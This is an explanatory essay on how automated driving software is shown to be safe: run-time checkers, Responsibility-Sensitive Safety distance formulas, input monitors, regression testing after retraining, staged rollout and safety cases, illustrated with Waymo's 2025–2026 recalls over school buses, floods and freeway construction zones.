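A fleet's past mileage is weak evidence about the safety of a new release, so developers look for parts of the safety argument that don't change with every release. One candidate is a run-time checker, a separate component that monitors or overrides the learned component while the vehicle drives. If the checker is small, engineers can verify it with conventional methods.

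After their workshops with Swedish engineers, Borg and colleagues recommended this kind of design, known as a "safety cage". The learned component proposes a path, typically several times a second. The checker calculates whether the car could still avoid a crash after following that path for a moment. If it could, the path goes to the steering and brakes unchanged. Otherwise the checker alters the path, for example by capping the acceleration, or triggers a fallback such as braking in the lane. The checker can be much simpler than the learned component because it doesn't have to find a good way through traffic.

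### When a checker helps

Suppose the learned component proposes a dangerous path once every 1,000 hours and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those paths (both figures are invented). If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every million hours. But suppose half of the dangerous paths arise because the detector missed a person, and the checker relies on the same detector. Even if its own code is flawless, the checker will pass all of those paths, and a dangerous path will get through about once every 2,000 hours.

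Retuning can also cancel the checker's safety benefit. If developers tune the network with the checker switched on, dangerous proposals barely affect the whole car's scores, because the checker catches most of them. If the network drifts to one dangerous proposal every 10 hours, one would get past even the independent checker every 10,000 hours. Engineers therefore need to track how often the checker intervenes as well as how often the car crashes.

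A safe action also has to be available when the checker intervenes. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the coming collision when it was probably too late to prevent it by braking. A fallback can also cause harm. The Cruise car in San Francisco had already stopped when it tried to pull over with a woman underneath. The checker therefore has to restrict the car during normal driving, not only in emergencies, so that braking will still work if something goes wrong.

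### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines limits on driving behaviour mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed it in 2017 as an interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. RSS doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can be used to check a neural network as easily as hand-written code.

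For the first rule, RSS defines a minimum following distance:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_own) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_lead)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time, ρ, is how long the rear car may take before it brakes, and a is the most it may accelerate in that time. The rear car must then brake at b_own or harder, while the front car brakes at b_lead at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, in which it speeds up for the whole response time. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

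Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at its minimum rate of 4 m/s². The lead car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 metres during the response time and reaches 22 m/s, then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres, so the required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

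| Change to one value | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Own minimum braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Response time 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m |
| Lead car's maximum braking 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

When the gap is too small, the car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a until the response time is over, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes starts from the fact that the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch. At the last safe moment, the gap was by definition long enough for the worst case. A car making the proper response does no worse than that, so it either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same reasoning applies whenever the gap becomes unsafe again.

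RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. RSS sets a limit on the car's movement for each nearby road user, and its definitions ensure that these limits don't contradict one another. The checker can therefore consider road users one at a time and apply the strictest limit, which keeps the computation small.

Other researchers have used this simplicity. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is a case study in formally verifying and testing RSS. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time, so that a program can monitor whether a car obeys them.

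The proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows only that a car following its rules won't cause a crash, as RSS defines cause. If every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions, but a car that follows them can still be hit by one that doesn't. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

That definition matters most for pedestrians. On a residential street, they have priority. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a standing pedestrian could move 50 cm before stopping again, so a car must be able to stop outside a half-metre circle around her. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a danger zone of roughly 15 metres, although the same calculation gives about 5. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may pass at normal speed. If she steps out too late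 for it to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, but the collision would still count under a quantitative risk norm.

RSS lets the car assume a maximum speed for hidden pedestrians. In an invented example, a child behind a parked car has to cover 1.5 metres in view before she reaches the robotaxi's path. If the checker assumes she walks at 1.5 m/s, it allows for one second of warning, but if she runs at 3 m/s there is only half a second. Whether a checker would have slowed the Waymo car outside the school in Santa Monica depends on the assumed maximum speed, which the proof doesn't determine.

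### Setting the checker's parameters

The checker also has to be tuned. Its parameters are few and have units, so they are much easier to review than network weights, but someone still has to choose their values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to do so, because a very high value for the lead car's braking makes the model more reliable but the driving extremely defensive. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". The *Parameter Discussion* in the documentation for Intel's open RSS library calls the listed values "only suggestions".

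Some researchers set the values from human driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, proposes a way to calibrate RSS on recordings of ordinary traffic. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, describes the institute's project to find representative values in existing US driving data. A car that uses such values should fit in with the traffic around it, but it may also copy bad habits, because people often follow too closely.

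*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) shows how easily a physical parameter turns into a tuned one. To analyse recordings from German motorways, the paper sets the rear car's minimum braking at 6 m/s² because this makes the RSS distance roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the paper's values give 48 metres, against 50 from the rule. The choice is reasonable for sorting recorded traffic. But if a car relied on this value while driving, its brakes would have to achieve at least 6 m/s², and a rule of thumb can't show that worn brakes on a wet road will do so.

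Another option is to estimate the values during the drive. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, infers braking and acceleration limits from how nearby vehicles have moved so far, partly to avoid being too cautious. This would be risky for a checker, since a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard. If the checker in the worked example estimated the lead car's maximum braking at 5 m/s², the required gap would shrink from 56.5 to 41.5 metres. If the lead car then braked at 8 m/s², the car behind could hit it at about 25 mph.

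*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculated how the gap RSS requires changes with its assumptions. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research and employed Weast, but the results are unfavourable to RSS. With both cars at 25 m/s (56 mph) and a response time of half a second, the required gap ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. On a good road, where the car behind was assumed to brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), it was 40.5 metres. If the car behind might be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, the gap grew to 695 metres. Passengers would be unlikely to accept a gap that long on a dry road, but if the car assumes dry tarmac, the safety proof doesn't cover ice.

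They also found a flaw in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with much better brakes can hit the lead car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is further back. If the rear car brakes at 1 g and the lead car is limited to 0.3 g, the original formula allows a following distance of zero, while the corrected one requires 1.4 metres. Mobileye's proof assumes that the rear car has the lower braking value, so a developer who enters a higher value for the rear car can invalidate the proof without changing the code.

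Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the ODD into many small regions, such as "54 to 56 mph on a dry, fairly flat divided highway", and proving safety separately within each. The car must then work out which region it is in from weather data, maps and its sensors. For example, a ball rolling into the street would switch it to a region where it must drive very slowly, because a child may follow. A new vehicle could be limited to 20 km/h in most conditions at first and gain faster regions as engineers validate them. This simplifies the proofs, but recognising the right region is a perception problem, and probably one for a learned component.

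IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), specifies a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in safety models such as RSS. The working group's slides, IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), contrast allowing for somebody jumping sideways into the road at any moment with allowing only for what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable". The standard takes the second approach.

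IEEE 3321-2024, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, gives separate guidance on choosing values for a particular scenario. The working group has also completed an amendment to the main standard, IEEE 2846. According to the group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. A developer can therefore comply fully with IEEE 2846 and still have a checker that never receives a pedestrian's position.

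Even with correct values, the model does not cover some events. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, states a "no comet" assumption, which excludes intrusions from outside the scenario. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a lead car that hits a boulder that has fallen on the road and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

RSS is still used despite these problems. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Network delay adds to the response time, and in the paper's worked example each extra tenth of a second adds about 3.3 metres to the gap.

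### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

RSS checks the path, but other run-time monitors check the network's input or its confidence. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs scores how much each image differs from the training data. The score may come from the network's confidence, from how far its internal values lie from those it produced on training images, or from disagreement between several copies of the network. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the car can slow down or hand over to a simpler system.

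The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained give a rough idea of how well the last method works. If disagreement between two copies were used as an alarm for unfamiliar images, it would miss 49% of the photographs that show objects in unusual settings. It would also go off falsely on 16% of the ordinary ones, which is more than one false alarm a second at ten frames a second.

Two copies of a network can agree on a wrong answer, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Each copy classified only about 26% of the unusual photographs correctly, but the two agreed on 49%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Copies share their training data, so if that data contains nobody in a wheelchair, all of them may miss a person who uses one.

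That test used general photographs and only two copies of the network, and larger networks have improved since. More copies would catch more disagreements, and waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the reaction. But a monitor that detects unfamiliar images can raise an alarm over a harmless new billboard and give none when the detector misses a person in an ordinary coat on an ordinary street. A monitor is most useful for gradual changes that affect everything the camera sees, such as fog or a dirty lens, when the car has time to slow down.

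### What perception missed

The main objection to run-time checkers is that their inputs may be wrong. A checker that gets its list of objects from the learned perception system can't protect a pedestrian who isn't on the list. RSS, for example, would calculate safe distances only to the listed objects. In Tempe, a checker that used the software's predictions would have repeated its errors about the woman's path.

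Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, with three perception subsystems that use different technologies and separately classify the situation as dangerous or harmless. The car treats it as dangerous if at least two subsystems classify it that way. The table compares this rule with others using invented error rates. It assumes that each subsystem misses 1 danger in 1,000, raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 harmless situations, and fails independently of the others.

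| The car reacts if danger is reported by | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one subsystem | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

To allow for failures that coincide, the paper uses a factor c, the number of times more often two subsystems may fail together than they would if their failures were independent. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability p per hour, the probability that the whole system makes a dangerous mistake is at most 6 × c × p². For a target of one dangerous mistake in a billion hours and c = 1, p can be as high as one in 77,000 hours. Developers could test for that rate with recordings on the order of 100,000 hours per subsystem, instead of a billion hours for the whole system.

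The saving depends entirely on c. If the subsystems always failed together, c would be 77,000 and the redundancy would achieve nothing. Testing each subsystem separately can't reveal the value of c. If two independent subsystems each made one mistake per 77,000 hours, they would fail together about once in 6 billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that c is no more than 10 would therefore take about 1.8 billion hours of shared recordings with no joint failure, which is more than the billion hours the design was meant to save.

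There are physical reasons to expect a low c for some pairs of sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that even when fog affects both camera and lidar, the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to report ones that aren't there. This is a good argument about weather, but it doesn't address a blocked view or shared training labels. A checker with its own crude detector for solid obstacles would avoid the labelling problem because it wouldn't have to distinguish pedestrians from other objects.

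### How companies describe their checking layers

Outsiders cannot easily test what companies publish about their own checkers. Waymo describes its checking layer as AI-based, so it may be quite different from the small, conventionally verified program originally proposed.

Mobileye was running RSS in its test fleet by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. The company has since described a scheme called primary, guardian and fallback, in which one subsystem makes a decision, a second checks it, and a third takes over if the second rejects it. As with voting, a single failure shouldn't cause an error.

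In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a related design in which the company's learned driving model runs alongside a conventional driving system. An evaluator switches to the conventional system when its confidence in the learned model is too low. The safety argument then depends heavily on whether the evaluator detects the learned model's errors.

Academic systems don't offer much reassurance either. Guan and colleagues note that some end-to-end systems keep safety filters, but they list run-time safety assurance among the field's open challenges. Interfuser, one of the systems they describe as having safety-oriented constraints, did badly in several QuantiVA tests.

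### The cost of stepping in

A checker that brakes unnecessarily can cause a crash, especially at high speed with another car close behind. Because dangerous proposals are rare and checks are frequent, most interventions will be mistakes, even with a very accurate checker. If it makes ten checks a second and wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, it will intervene needlessly 36 times in 1,000 hours, compared with the single dangerous path in the earlier invented example.

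The checker may still be worth having. Suppose 1 needless hard braking in 1,000 injures someone, and stopping a dangerous path prevents an injury half the time. In 1,000 hours, the checker then causes 0.036 injuries and prevents 0.5. If it wrongly rejects one safe path in 10,000 instead, it causes 3.6 injuries, and the car is safer without it. Passengers would complain about the braking long before that, and developers would be tempted to loosen the thresholds or add a delay, as Uber did.

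Developers can also make each intervention milder. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to driver assistance with a braking profile that builds up smoothly instead of starting at full force, while keeping the formal guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect sensors affected by fog to force the car to drive slowly, so that a needless stop does less harm. Gentle braking works when a car is closing in on slower traffic 60 metres ahead, but not when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car doing 25 mph, because the car needs nearly all of that distance to stop with full braking.

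## Checking a new release after retraining or retuning

Whenever developers retrain a network, adjust a planner weight or loosen a checker's threshold, they produce a new release. If a fleet gets an update every six weeks, nobody has time to validate each release as though the last one had never existed. Engineers instead try to show that the new release is at least as safe as the one already on the road, usually in seven steps:

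1. Freeze the release. Engineers fix the code, the weights and every setting, and record a checksum so that the cars will run exactly what the engineers tested.
2. Analyse which behaviour the change could affect.
3. Rerun the old tests to look for regressions, which are things that the old release did correctly and the new one doesn't.
4. Compare the two releases scenario by scenario.
5. Run the new release silently in cars that the old release is driving.
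6. Install it in a small part of the fleet, then in more of it.
7. Monitor the cars, and roll back to the old release if something goes wrong.

### What a change can reach

For ordinary code, the second step follows the structure of the program. Suppose an engineer changes the tracker so that it reports a pedestrian after three frames instead of two. A tool can list every function that uses the tracker's output, directly or indirectly. The list will include prediction and planning but probably not the code that unlocks the doors. The engineer reruns the tests for everything listed and keeps the old results for the rest.

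A tool that traces what a change could affect doesn't help with a retrained network. Training may have changed every weight, and almost every output depends on almost every weight, so the tool would correctly list everything as possibly changed. Developers can limit what might change by retraining only part of the network. Many perception networks have shared early layers followed by separate branches, such as one for pedestrians and one for traffic lights. If developers freeze the shared layers and retrain only the traffic-light branch, the pedestrian scores for a given image stay the same. But the planner uses both outputs, so the car may now approach a crossing faster and have less room to stop for the same pedestrian.

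Even a correct list may not lead anyone to the right test, as happened with a Waymo release dated 20 August 2025. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), its software already had a feature to stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

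The feature was old, but according to Waymo the error appeared only with the August release. An impact analysis would have listed the feature because it depends on the predictions, but it would also have listed much of the planner, so someone would still have had to think of testing a car that waits beside a loading school bus.

### Ninety failures instead of a hundred

In an invented comparison, a developer runs 10,000 simulated scenarios on both releases. The old release fails 100 and the new one fails 90.

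| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,850 | 50 |
| Old release fails | 60 | 40 |

Suppose a new release passes 60 scenarios that the previous release failed, but fails 50 that the previous release passed. The overall failure rate reflects only the net gain of 10. If 30 of the 50 new failures involve someone in a wheelchair, the new release handles wheelchair users worse than before, but a manager who sees only the failure rate will think the car has improved.

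It isn't even clear that the new release is better on average. In 9,890 scenarios both releases gave the same result, so those can't help to choose between them. A paired test, in this case McNemar's test, uses only the 110 that changed. If the releases were equally good, each changed scenario would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken) = (60 − 50) ÷ √110 ≈ 0.95

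The usual threshold for z is 1.96. If two releases were equally good, z would exceed 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time and reach 0.95 about a third of the time, so this result doesn't establish an improvement. If the proportions stayed the same, the developer would need about 42,000 scenarios to reach the threshold. A release that fixed 10 scenarios and broke none would have the same totals, 100 and 90, but its z would be 3.2.

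The test also assumes that scenarios change independently, but a test suite often contains many variants of one scene. If the 110 changed scenarios came in groups of five that always changed together, the developer would have only 12 independent fixes and 10 independent breaks, and z would fall to 0.43.

Flaky scenarios, which can pass on one run and fail on another with the same software, add false fixes and false breaks. Rerunning them helps, but the developer has to rerun the 60 fixes as well as the 50 breaks. Rerunning only the breaks removes false breaks but leaves the false fixes in the count, which makes the new release look better than it is.

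Someone then has to decide what to do about the remaining breaks. Fifty scenarios are few enough for engineers to watch each one and judge how much harm it could do and how often it would occur on the road. A rule against any break would block nearly every retrained network, and a rule based on the average would allow the wheelchair failures.

### Training a network to keep its successes

Regressions can be common even when average accuracy doesn't change. For example, two of D'Amour's ResNet-50 copies were about equally accurate but disagreed on 16% of ordinary images. If a developer replaced one with the other, the new copy could misclassify up to 8% of the images that the old one got right, while correcting just as many of the old one's errors. The true share is lower because both copies were wrong in some of the disagreements. For the larger BiT model, whose copies disagreed on 6% of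 images, the limit is 3%.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied such updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* because new errors would catch out people who had learned when to trust the old model. They measured compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which is 9,850 ÷ 9,900, or 99.5%, in the invented comparison. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three classification tasks, none in driving. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss.

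*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to image classifiers. Its loss combines the usual error against the correct labels with a measure of how far the new network's outputs are from the old network's. This measure counts for more on images that the old network classified correctly. The method reduced the number of images that the old network classified correctly but the new one did not. Using several networks together as the old model reduced it further.

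A stronger penalty for departing from the old network's answers leaves the new network less room to improve, so the penalty's strength becomes one more parameter to tune. The penalty also works only through the training examples, so if those include no wheelchairs, it does nothing to preserve any ability the old network had to detect them. Applying the penalty to planning is harder still, because an image usually has one correct label but a traffic scene may have several safe paths. Penalizing departures from the old path would also discourage the new network from choosing a better one.

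### Tuning against the same scenarios

A test suite becomes weaker evidence each time developers use it to choose or adjust a release. Suppose a team trains several candidates that all have the same true failure rate as the old release, 1%, and keeps whichever fails the fewest scenarios in a suite of 10,000. The candidates' failure counts will vary by chance around 100, with a standard deviation of about 10.

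| Candidates tried (invented) | Expected failures of the best one | Expected failures of the same one on 10,000 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 88 | 100 |
| 20 | 81 | 100 |
| 100 | 75 | 100 |

With 20 candidates, the team would typically report a 19% improvement that doesn't exist. The table assumes that candidates fail independently. Real candidates tend to fail the same hard scenarios, so picking the best one inflates the score less than the table shows.

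Automated driving teams look at each failed scenario and adjust the system until it passes. After enough rounds, the car may pass all 10,000 scenarios in the suite, and the score then shows mainly that the team has fixed the failures it could see. The suite can still catch an old fault that comes back, but the team can no longer use it to estimate the failure rate.

For that estimate, the team needs held-out scenarios, which nobody has used for training, tuning or choosing between candidates. All variants of one scene have to go on the same side of the split, and preferably all scenes from one location, given how much familiar locations raised the scores in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. A held-out set becomes less reliable when developers respond to a release's failures on it, because they have begun tuning against it. They can replace the used scenarios with new ones from recent driving,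 or let an outside body keep the set and report only totals.

Held-out sets tend to be small because a rare near miss placed in the set can't be used for training. A release with a 1% failure rate will fail about 10 of 1,000 held-out scenarios, give or take 3, so a set of that size is far too small to distinguish a rate of 1.0% from one of 0.9%.

How much reuse inflates scores in practice is less certain. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, which researchers had been reusing for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. They attributed the fall to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. This gives some reassurance about picking models by their scores, but less about driving, where a team can study every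 failure and write a fix for it.

### Silent running

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new release receives live sensor data and computes paths while the old release drives the car. This tests the new release on real streets without its errors putting anyone at risk.

This kind of test seems well suited to catching the school-bus error. While the old release kept the car stopped, the new one would sometimes have planned a path past the bus, and a program could have flagged the difference. Waymo didn't report in its filing whether it ran the August release silently, or what it found if it did.

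Finding the important disagreements takes a lot of work. The hypothetical fleet from the mileage calculations drives 4 million miles a week, which is about 133,000 hours at 30 mph. At ten paths a second, the new release would compute 4.8 billion paths a week. If it disagreed sharply with the old release on one path in a million, engineers would have 4,800 cases to sort every week.

A silent test also can't show the results of the new release's decisions, because the old release controls the car. Suppose the old release passes a row of parked cars at 15 mph and the new one would pass it at 17. The new release still computes every path from the car's actual speed of 15 mph. If a child steps out, the test shows what the new release would do at 15 mph, even though it would have been driving at 17.

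### Staged deployment and rollback

To see those results, developers have to let the new release drive. They can limit the harm by starting with a few cars.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the new release makes a serious error once every 100,000 miles. The developer installs it in 1% of the fleet for a week. Those vehicles drive 40,000 miles, which gives a 33% chance of seeing the error at least once. A second week at 10% of the fleet brings the total to 440,000 miles and the chance to 99%. Over the two weeks the public is exposed to about four such errors, compared with 40 a week if the whole fleet had the release. If the error happens only once in 10 million miles, the chance of seeing it in those two weeks is 4%. A staged rollout therefore catches common regressions but misses most rare ones before the release reaches the whole fleet.

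Someone also has to notice the errors and trace their cause. Waymo deployed the August 2025 release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known school-bus event on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, a safety committee approved a hotfix, a software change outside the normal release schedule.

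In principle, Waymo could have removed the error sooner by rolling back to the software from before August. But a rollback also brings back every fault the newer release fixed, which in the invented comparison means 60 scenarios. Waymo doesn't discuss a rollback in its filing.

When a new release repairs a hazard, slow deployment leaves the fault in cars that haven't yet been updated. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo installed the improved software over seven weeks, from 7 November to 26 December 2024. The last of the 16 collisions in the filing happened during that period, on 11 December, though Waymo doesn't say which software the car was running. The school-bus hotfix took 12 days to reach every car, from 5 to 17 November 2025, and a Waymo car received a citation for passing a bus on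 14 November.

### School buses after the fix

All the affected cars already had the hotfix when Waymo filed the school-bus recall on 10 December 2025. The company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district had told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Those five are hard to interpret because some may have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix.

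NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, well after the rollout. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. A regression suite that runs only the onboard software can't reproduce that failure, so the suite has to include wrong answers from remote staff.

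On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. The agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the hotfix, so cars continued to pass stopped buses, but the hotfix may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in broad use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the hotfix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next nine months of school (both figures are invented). Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, yet the monthly rate fell by two-thirds. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's document marks the total as confidential,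 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If true, this is encouraging, but citations undercount incidents, since the first event in Waymo's own filing didn't lead to one.

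The documents also give different numbers of vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the agency's estimate of 2,000 when it opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025. Waymo, which knew what software each car had, put the number at 3,067 in its recall two months later. The 2026 query covers 2,895, which are probably the cars from the original recall that were still in use. That would mean 172 had left the fleet. The 2,895 can't be the whole fifth-generation fleet, because another recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 cars of that generation. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published an explanation.

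### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Two other problems in 2026 led Waymo first to restrict where its cars could go, and only later to change how they drove.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles and describes these limits as an interim remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to amend the filing to describe a final remedy.

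Later in May, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The limits had in effect narrowed the ODD, but narrowing it protects a car only if someone can predict where the water will be.

The freeway problem followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up among the signs and lights (*Waymo recalls thousands of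 robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo halted freeway driving and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. This time it changed the driving software, so that cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

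Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo counted 11 more incidents in which cars entered closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

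On 19 November Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, without a software fix ready. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The same day it filed another recall, about officers directing traffic by hand, for which it had finished the software update on 6 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* links this recall to a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view.

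In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman criticises Waymo for trusting three quick fixes too soon. He counts the school-bus hotfix, the flood restrictions and the first freeway restrictions, and he asks whether a switch to end-to-end learning has made faults harder to repair. The pattern is a good reason to doubt how Waymo validated those fixes, but it is poor evidence about end-to-end learning, because the flood and freeway measures limited operation and did not change how the network drives. The closed-lane incidents after June are more relevant to his question, since they followed a change to the driving software itself, but they happened after Koopman wrote.

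The June filing comes closest to describing a tuning problem. Waymo attributes the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. In a planner that adds up weighted penalties, too low a weight on entering a closed lane could make the car drive between cones to avoid something else. A hand-written rule that ranked the hazards in the wrong order could do the same, as could a network trained on too few roadworks. If the car didn't recognise the zone at all, the fault was in perception.

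The school-bus filing is equally ambiguous, since a changed prediction method could mean retrained weights, a new network design or new code. None of the filings by itself shows that parameter tuning caused the behaviour. Waymo left the cause-of-defect field on NHTSA's form empty in the school-bus, flood and June construction-zone filings.

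## Assembling and judging the safety case

A proof covers one set of weights, a simulation depends on its traffic model, road mileage builds up slowly, and a run-time checker can miss the same things the detector misses. Developers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

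*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A log of 10,000 successful night tests supports the claim only if those tests resemble real night driving, so the argument must include reasons to believe they do.

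The following short case uses invented figures. Its top claim is that one release of a city robotaxi hits a crossing pedestrian at most once per million hours. The developer argues for it in three steps:

1. The car has to react to a crossing pedestrian once every 100 hours.
2. With its run-time checker switched off, it would hit 1 in 1,000 of them, or one every 100,000 hours.
3. The checker prevents 19 in 20 of those collisions, which leaves one every 2 million hours.

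| Evidence (invented) | What it supports | Assumption that retuning could break |
|---|---|---|
| Road data: 1,000 encounters in 100,000 hours | One encounter per 100 hours | The car still drives at the same speeds on the same kinds of street |
| Simulation: 100 collisions in 100,000 encounters | 1 failure in 1,000 | The simulated traffic still includes the situations where this version fails |
| Proof: on 5,000 test pictures, no blend between daylight and dusk makes the detector lose the pedestrian | Simulating only daylight and full dusk is enough | The car runs exactly the weights that the proof covers |
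| Checker: it stopped the car in 190 of 200 deliberately caused failures | 19 in 20 | The detector rarely misses the same people as the checker's own sensor |

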